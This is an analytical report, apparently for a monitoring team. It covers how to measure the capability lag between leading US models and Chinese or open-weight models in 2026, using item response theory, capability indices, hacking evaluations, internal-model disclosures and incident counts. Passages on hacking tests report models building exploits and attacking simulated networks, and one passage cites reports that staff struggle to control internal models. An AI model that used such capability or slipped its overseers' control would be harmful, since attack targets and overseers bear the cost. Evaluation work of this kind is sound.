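Raw test scores are poor for tracking trends because models eventually get nearly everything right. In CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, all four models scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 to 10 percentage points ahead of the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But on a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%, so an analyst who tracked only mathematics would have missed most of the difference. Switching to harder tests helps, but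 the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, since 40% on a new test may take more ability than 95% on the old one. A capability index avoids this problem by placing models and tests on one scale.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from psychological and educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Every model has a capability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

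p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises to 73% if its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

Nobody can observe a model's capability or a task's difficulty directly, so a program estimates both from test results. It starts with guesses, calculates how probable the actual successes and failures would be if those guesses were right, and adjusts the guesses to make that probability as high as possible. A task that even weak models solve gets a low difficulty estimate, and a model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high capability estimate. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough, so an analyst can replace an old benchmark with a harder one without starting a new series.

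The formula is easier to use with odds, because a given lead in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts capability to points so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in the Elo ratings of chess players:

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(lead / 400)

CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800. The lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, but how large it looks depends on the task:

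| Chance that V4 Pro solves the task | Predicted chance for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

Hong's article on V4 Pro confused odds with probability. A caption in The Decoder made the same mistake, describing a 400-point difference on a later CAISI chart as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task. A 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a 20% chance to 71%.

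The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions unchanged, so it makes no sense to express a lead as a percentage of a score. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, did this when it put the best US model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. That lead was 39 points on Arena, the site where people compare models. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same lead would become about 9%. Under either scale, 39 points multiplies the odds by 1.25, so voters should prefer the US model about 56% of the time.

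Even the 56% measures only preference. Voters may have little reason to choose between two good answers to an easy question, so a vote can be close even when one model is much better at hard tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index estimates two numbers for each benchmark. The difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with capability:

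expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose Heron 3 has a capability of 158 and takes two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150. It should score 83% on the one with a slope of 0.2, but only 60% on the one with a slope of 0.05. The benchmark with the steeper slope is better at separating models of similar capability, and the index takes this into account.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 159. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

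Epoch AI recalculates the scores when new results arrive, so points from different editions may not be comparable. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 data, those two models were 2.7 points apart. A monitor should record the edition each score came from, and check how the scores of a few older models changed before comparing scores across editions.

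### Calculating lag

Lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The most direct way to measure it is to find when a leading model first reached the follower's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 trailed by 153 days, or about five months.

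Leading models improve in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two leading models. The estimated lag can change by weeks or months depending on which of the two is used for comparison. scaling01 reports both estimates as a range. It also fits a line through the leading models' scores and measures the lag from that line, which smooths out the jumps but can hide a real change in pace.

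The second method divides the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. These figures imply that the frontier advanced about 2 points a month.

The actual rate at the time seems to have been lower. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose 9.4 points in eight and a half months, or 1.1 points a month. At that rate, an 8-point gap corresponds to about seven months.

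Most of the difference probably comes from Epoch AI's generous definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model's main estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. The 5% rule also makes it easier for a model with few test results to "catch up" with a stronger one, because its score is more uncertain.

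The rate of progress can change too. If the scale has stayed the same since May, the frontier rose by nearly 15 points between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, or 2.2 points a month. At that rate, an 8-point gap would be a lag of less than four months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if the followers are no closer in capability.

CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, so GPT-5 probably also scored around 800 points on CAISI's scale. Eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out, GPT-5.5 reached 1,260, a gain of about 54 points a month. At that rate, the odds of solving a given task double every ten weeks.

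Both methods look backward. A forecast of how long a follower will need to reach the leader's current level can give quite a different answer. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models about six months behind the frontier, but projected that they would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model.

### Why the estimates for 2026 disagree

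Besides CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro and Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models, the main estimates include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight Chinese model, and Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models. Two others cover only hacking. They are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

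| Estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | 6 months, from the release dates |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
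| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests greatly affects the estimate. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, including all three mathematics tests. It fell behind mainly in hacking, software engineering and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning test in the table counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months implies that eight months is too long, and anyone who agrees can reasonably question that weighting and note that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. But averaging only the tests that a developer chose to report would be worse.

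The drop in CAISI's estimated lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, may be due in large part to a change of tests, so it does not necessarily mean that Chinese models were catching up. For GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, V4 Pro's weak point, and added a new hacking test. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4 Pro, and on the seven tests outside hacking that CAISI used for both models, their scores differed by about two percentage points at most.

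Small details of the test setup can also change the estimate. CAISI used a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. For a model that solves 95% of the problems, a drop to 90% cuts the odds of solving a problem from 19 to 1 to 9 to 1. On CAISI's scale, that is about 130 points, or more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

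The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also seems to depend heavily on whether the tests are public. An analysis of 17 benchmarks compared the dates when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each score threshold, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

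The likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, whether or not they intend to. Epoch AI gives a similar reason why its four-month estimate may be too short. But private tests may overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some "private" questions may also have leaked to developers of closed models.

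Epoch AI's own estimates differ because they measure different gaps. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by three months on average. It found that Chinese models trailed by seven months over nearly the same period, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, count only toward the first figure. The seven-month average also includes the 14 months between GPT-4's release and the first Chinese model to beat it, in May 2024. Epoch AI probably also defined catching up differently in the two estimates, since the comparison of countries requires a follower to come within one point of the leader.

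In hacking, the lag depends on the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best models released four months earlier. It then ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so its results may slightly underestimate them.

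The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. However, GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and open-weight models had yet to match them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, brought them closer. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their account is compatible with Barry's figure of six to seven months. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on at least one very different test, of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch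 AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Kimi K3 and the "erased" lead

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Its main evidence came from Arena, where K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less. Axios contrasted this with CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek and suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute drew a similar conclusion in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

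Axios compares different models on different measures, setting DeepSeek's average over five domains against Moonshot's results in votes on web pages and text. K3 may have been the best model for building attractive web pages, which is a useful skill. But the article describes it as level with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago", which means K3 was still weeks behind and the lead had not been erased.

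Moonshot's own results were similarly selective. Of the 35 benchmarks it published scores on, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested hacking or the handling of very long texts. K3 still scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark.

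CAISI had seen a similar pattern in an earlier Moonshot model. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

A week after K3's release, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They assessed only hacking, with two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

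| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% for Mythos Preview, in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs of "The Last Ones" | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

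The first two rows give different impressions of the gap. The ExploitBench score includes credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash, and K3's 32% was only six percentage points below the 38% that Opus 4.8 scored in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. But K3 never completed the final step that gives an attacker control. For the bank's security team, that zero is more informative than the 32%, although one successful attack on the simulated network is also bad news. The ExploitBench scores need some caution, because CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave that model 21% on the test, not 24%.

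These results do not show how far behind K3 was in general. The institutes did not test web design, mathematics or office work, and they did not convert the gap into months. K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

The institutes also switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public uses those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The bank needs an estimate of the lag in what criminals can use, which can differ from the lag in capability.

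For general capability, the available indices gave K3 quite different lags:

| Index or judgment | Estimated lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 95 days, or about 3 months |
| ECI, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Zvi Mowshowitz's judgment | At least 4 months, with 6 as the median guess |

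The testing firm Artificial Analysis produces the first two indices. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, which makes it a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a weaker one to general ability. The ECI estimate was preliminary and used some of Moonshot's own scores, which may have helped K3. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that the lag had shortened but added that "the months are denser now", because each month brings more progress than before.

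In July, K3 appeared to be about three to six months behind leading US models overall, level or ahead in web design, and clearly behind in building exploits. The US lead had probably become shorter.

### The gap in December 2026

By December, Moonshot had replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, the source of the 95-day figure for K3 above. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on September 1.

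The second method gives a similar estimate. Claude Fable 5 had at least 323 points in June, so the frontier rose by at most 45 points in the five months before Fable 5.2's release, or about 9 points a month. At that rate, K3.1 Pro's 31-point gap corresponds to about three and a half months.

The measured lag depends on the date chosen. K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.1 by 52 days on October 23, when Moonshot's customers first got access, by 64 days on November 4, when the weights came out, and by 93 days on December 3, although the model itself had not changed. Any comparison with K3's 95 days should use the 64 days, because Raschka measured both lags on the day the weights became public.

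A gap in points can change much faster than a lag. On the day of its hosted release, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (58), and ahead of Fable 5.1 (53), according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By December 4, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap probably grew mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the index from time to time, so Raschka used the Progress Index for comparisons over time.

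The December figures also help to separate China's lag behind the United States from open-weight models' lag behind closed ones, which people often treat as the same gap. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was therefore about three months behind the closed American frontier and about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. The same 93 days could be reported as the lag for Chinese models or for open models, but an American company that wants an open-weight model and refuses to run Chinese ones would face a lag of nearly six months.

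The lag in hacking is again longer than the lag on the general index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so K3.1 Pro was about four to five months behind when Moonshot released it. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since its July estimate. Even so, anyone with enough computing power could now run a model that hacks as well as the best models of June, and the bank's repair schedule should reflect that.

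These results also show the risk of extending a trend line to zero. In *Prediction*, Dborin measured how far open-weight models lagged on the Intelligence Index and forecast that a frontier open-source model would come out on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

All of these lags compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Moonshot may have done so too, since its API was already answering requests for "kimi-k3-1" 25 days before the release. So the lag between the laboratories could be longer or shorter than the lag between their products.

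## What news monitoring misses and how to estimate the gap

In 2026, the public first learned of some of the strongest AI models through mathematical results rather than releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. In October, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out where the unexplained "seed" numbers in widely used US cryptography standards came from.

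A monitor of releases could have detected nothing in these cases until the companies chose to publish. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI published the proof on October 26. That delay was only eight days, but a company that doesn't disclose when it got a result could hide a delay of months.

### What a result reveals about an internal model

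A published proof shows that a model could do at least this much by a certain date. It is a poor measure of the model's general capability, since companies announce successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. The result also depends on computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. With that much computing power, a released model might have found some of the same proofs.

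An unreleased model may also have users outside the company. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November, a research system built by the startup PSI on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by the third day of its run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates two questions that people often merge: who can use a model, and whether the developer uses it for sensitive work such as AI research. The first answer doesn't settle the second, because a developer may use a released model for sensitive work and leave an unreleased one idle. A monitor should record the two answers in separate fields.

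### How far ahead internal models are

Mills's sources describe the unreleased models as far more powerful than the released ones, but the article gives no number. The available figures are mostly old, and they measure different things:

| Model or estimate | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 months | Internal availability to release |
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | End of pretraining, the main stage of training, to release |
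| o1 | 10 months | First known existence of "Q*", its forerunner, to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 month | Internal use to published test results |
| Redwood Research guess | 2.5 months | Value of an employee's private information |

The six months for GPT-4 come from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also seem to have had internal users before release. The other figures come from Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an undated post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck's median guess is that the information from working at a leading developer is as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future. That guess covers safety techniques and office politics as well as new models, so it is not an estimate of the capability gap. Buck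 also thought competition was forcing companies to release models soon after training them.

That may be changing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. One interviewee thought a company might train a large model, use it to teach smaller, cheaper ones, and sell only those. The large model would then never have a release date, so nobody could calculate its lead in months.

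Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen because a release takes work on safeguards, legal review and interfaces that a company could put into its next model instead. Patel also points out that the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. The frontier's pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubled during 2026, from about 1.1 to 2.2 points a month, so a three-month lead grew from about 3 points to nearly 7.

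For now, a monitor can only give a wide range for the scores of the best internal models. If these models are one to seven months ahead and progress continues at 2.2 points a month, they would score 2 to 15 points above Claude Fable 5.2's 174. The range is based on old cases and would be too low if companies have recently started waiting longer to release models, so the monitor should store it separately from measured scores.

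### DeepSeek and the month before the crash

Sometimes all the facts are public and most people still notice late. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the stock market reacted 32 days later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek previews R1-Lite, a model that reasons at length before it answers |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, with its weights and a training cost of $5.6 million |
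| Mid-January 2025 | DeepSeek launches a free chatbot app |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with its weights |
| January 27, 2025 | The app leads Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia's shares fall 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion |

A monitor that watched model-hosting sites could have opened a record for V3 on December 26. The November preview of R1-Lite was an even earlier signal. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, and DeepSeek showed something similar only 69 days later. The evidence of R1-Lite's performance came from DeepSeek, but anyone could have tried the model.

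Noticing V3 was easier than recognising how unusual it was. Buck recalls that the model was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies. Regularly measuring how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones would have helped. *How far behind are open models?*, the analysis of 17 benchmarks that found a longer lag on private tests, also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The analysis came later, but a monitor could have run its own tests on V3 in December and on R1 in January.

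DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure was public for a month before investors panicked about it, and many of them misread it. The figure was DeepSeek's estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. An event record would have preserved this distinction if it had a field for "cost of final training run" rather than just "cost".

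None of these signals pointed to January 27 in particular. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was also close to the best closed models, and no crash followed. To test whether an alert rule would have been useful, an analyst should apply it to every release of 2024 and count the false alarms, because almost any rule looks good if DeepSeek is the only test case. The app's climb up the download chart in the week after January 20 was probably the best late warning. An alert based on article counts would have come around the time of the crash or only a few days before it.

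### More reports or more incidents

By the OECD's count, media-reported AI incidents rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, or about three and a half times. The number of incidents that happened may have risen by more or less than that:

reported incidents = incidents that happened × share that got reported

Suppose the media reported 10% of incidents in 2022, so that 920 happened each month. The rise to 324 reports would then fit very different histories:

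| Share reported in 2025 | Incidents a month in 2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,240 | 3.5 times as many |
| 20% | 1,620 | 76% more |
| 35% | About 920 | None |

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents gets reported. The OECD says the reported incidents are probably only a subset of the total. The share that gets reported very likely rose after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because newspapers assigned more reporters to AI. The OECD says on its monitor's web page that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If that is true of the whole period, AI news grew even faster than incident reports. The fall in incidents as a share of AI news is not evidence that AI became safer, because much of the additional news could be about product launches and stock prices.

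Some of the incidents in the OECD's monitor had not happened. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, studied its entries for the United States from January 2023 to August 2024. The monitor had marked 25% of all incidents, and 35% of incidents affecting workers, as future threats. An article warning that AI might replace illustrators could therefore count as much as one about illustrators who had lost their jobs. The OECD introduced its current procedure in November 2024, so a comparison of 2022 with 2025 is fair only if it used the same procedure to classify both years' articles.

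A separate count, the AI Incident Database, also shows an increase. RockCyber, a security blog, cites 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. This is weak confirmation because that database also depends on the media. RockCyber notes that the database's entries dipped in 2022 because of limits on collection, so measuring growth from that year would exaggerate it. The two sources can differ widely on a single topic. Ledford found 600 incidents involving workers in the OECD's data and 57 in the AI Incident Database, although the two searches used different definitions and periods.

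Total counts also don't show which types of report are rising or falling. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, according to TIME, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. But a theme's share can fall even as its incidents become more common, if another theme grows faster.

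Incident counts can also understate harm. TIME cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. That is about 160,000 images a day, and a database could record all of them as one incident. AI use has grown so much since 2022 that harmful incidents may really have tripled, but showing this would require sources that don't depend on editors' interest, such as court cases or compulsory accident reports. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions. News coverage will probably skew the submissions too, because people are more likely to report a kind of harm they have just read about.

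### Estimating missed events from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for lists of events. Suppose a monitor found 40 model releases in a quarter, a researcher working separately found 35, and 28 releases were on both lists.

The monitor found 28 of the researcher's 35 releases, or 80%. If the researcher's list is a fair sample of all releases, the monitor's recall is about 80%, and the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. As a formula,

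total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number on both

| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| On list A | 28 | 12 |
| Not on list A | 7 | About 3 |

The two lists contain 47 different releases, so about three are on neither. Chance has a large effect on this estimate because the lists are short, and a standard uncertainty calculation gives a range of zero to about seven missing releases.

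The estimate is too low if some entries in one list were copied from the other. Suppose there were actually 60 releases and the monitor found 40 of them. The researcher found 21 independently, 14 of which were also on the monitor's list, and then copied another 14 from it. The researcher's list has 35 releases, 28 of which are also on the monitor's list. The formula again gives a total of 50 and three missing releases, but the true number missing is 13. The estimate would also be too low if both lists included entries copied from a third, such as a popular newsletter.

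Fame has a similar effect even without copying. Suppose 25 of the releases came from famous developers and were on both lists. Among smaller developers, the monitor found 15 releases and the researcher found 10, with only 3 in common. The totals are still 40 and 35, with 28 in common. But applying the formula to smaller developers alone gives 15 × 10 / 3 = 50 releases, or 75 in all, of which 28 are on neither list. An overlap of three is too small for a precise estimate, but the monitor should clearly estimate recall separately for each group rather than report a single figure for OpenAI and an unknown laboratory.

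Some mistakes raise the estimate. If the lists use different names for the same model and a program fails to match four pairs, the overlap drops from 28 to 24 and the estimated total rises to 58. Lists that specialise in different countries also raise the estimate, because they overlap less than independent lists would. The best pair of lists covers the same kinds of release but finds them in different ways, for example one through news and the other through new files on model-hosting sites. A third list helps show whether two of them are dependent.

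The method assumes that every release had some chance of appearing on each list. An internal model that no employee or web page has mentioned has no chance of appearing on either, so the formula would give 50 whether the developers had no such models or a hundred. Later disclosures provide a little more information. When a company reveals that it was using a model months earlier, an analyst can check whether the monitor had any record of it at the time. The share of missed models found this way is a minimum, since some models will never become public.

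### Buildings, accounts and job adverts

Satellite images can show new computing capacity long before it trains a model, because a large data centre takes many months to build. The analyst identifies the cooling equipment, estimates how much heat it can remove, and converts that into electrical power and then into a number of chips. If a Northlake site can cool 200 megawatts and each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and other equipment, the site can run about 100,000 chips. Building permits help check the estimate. Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits together to track the largest American sites.

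The images give an upper limit on what fits in the building. The building may be half empty, and the chips may be running existing models for customers instead of training a new one. The chips can also belong to a cloud company that rents them to several developers. Small projects are even harder to identify. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need only about 4 megawatts on the assumption above, and a site that small would not stand out from the air.

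Stock-market filings reveal contracts and spending that a developer would otherwise keep private. Anthropic's filing before its 2026 share sale gave the first real look at its finances, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Tully's article describes Anthropic's commitments as booming, and its headline mentions a "$441 billion asterisk". The $441 billion and $800 billion figures may cover different contracts or years, so the monitor should take the amounts from the filing and record what each one includes.

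A filing can also contain a statement about capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The statement is better evidence than a press release because companies have legal reasons to mention such possibilities to investors, but "may" doesn't specify how likely Anthropic thought this was.

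Revenue is a poor guide to capability. CAISI reports that Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of $105 million in all of 2025. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion, 160 times as much, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, yet CAISI's results put Z.ai's best model only about six months behind the American frontier.

Job adverts are easy to collect and can reveal a company's plans. If Northlake has only ever sold text models and advertises 20 jobs for robot engineers in a month, it is probably planning to work on robots. A monitor should record when each advert appears and disappears, since companies leave some up after filling the job and repost others. Adverts provide almost no information about a finished internal model. They are also becoming a weaker sign of research effort as AI does more of the research.

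### Employees and evaluators

Employees know about models that leave no trace outside the company. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, but readers can't tell how many had used the models and how many had only heard about them from colleagues. The sources said that the internal models are extremely powerful, which flatters both companies, and that staff struggle to control them. The second claim is embarrassing, so it is more credible coming from an employee loyal to the company, but an employee who wants development to stop would have a motive to make both claims.

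The companies' replies are first-hand evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. A monitor can record the delay as Anthropic's own statement and leave the model's name blank.

An outside evaluator with access to internal data can learn more. METR had a small team inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. The team did the work of two to three full-time employees and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

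With internal models included, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

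Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The agreement let METR say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, which is much better than no disclosure. But the many articles about the result still count as one source, because they all rely on METR's assessment.

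The same access showed how a company's public wording can differ from its private estimate. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

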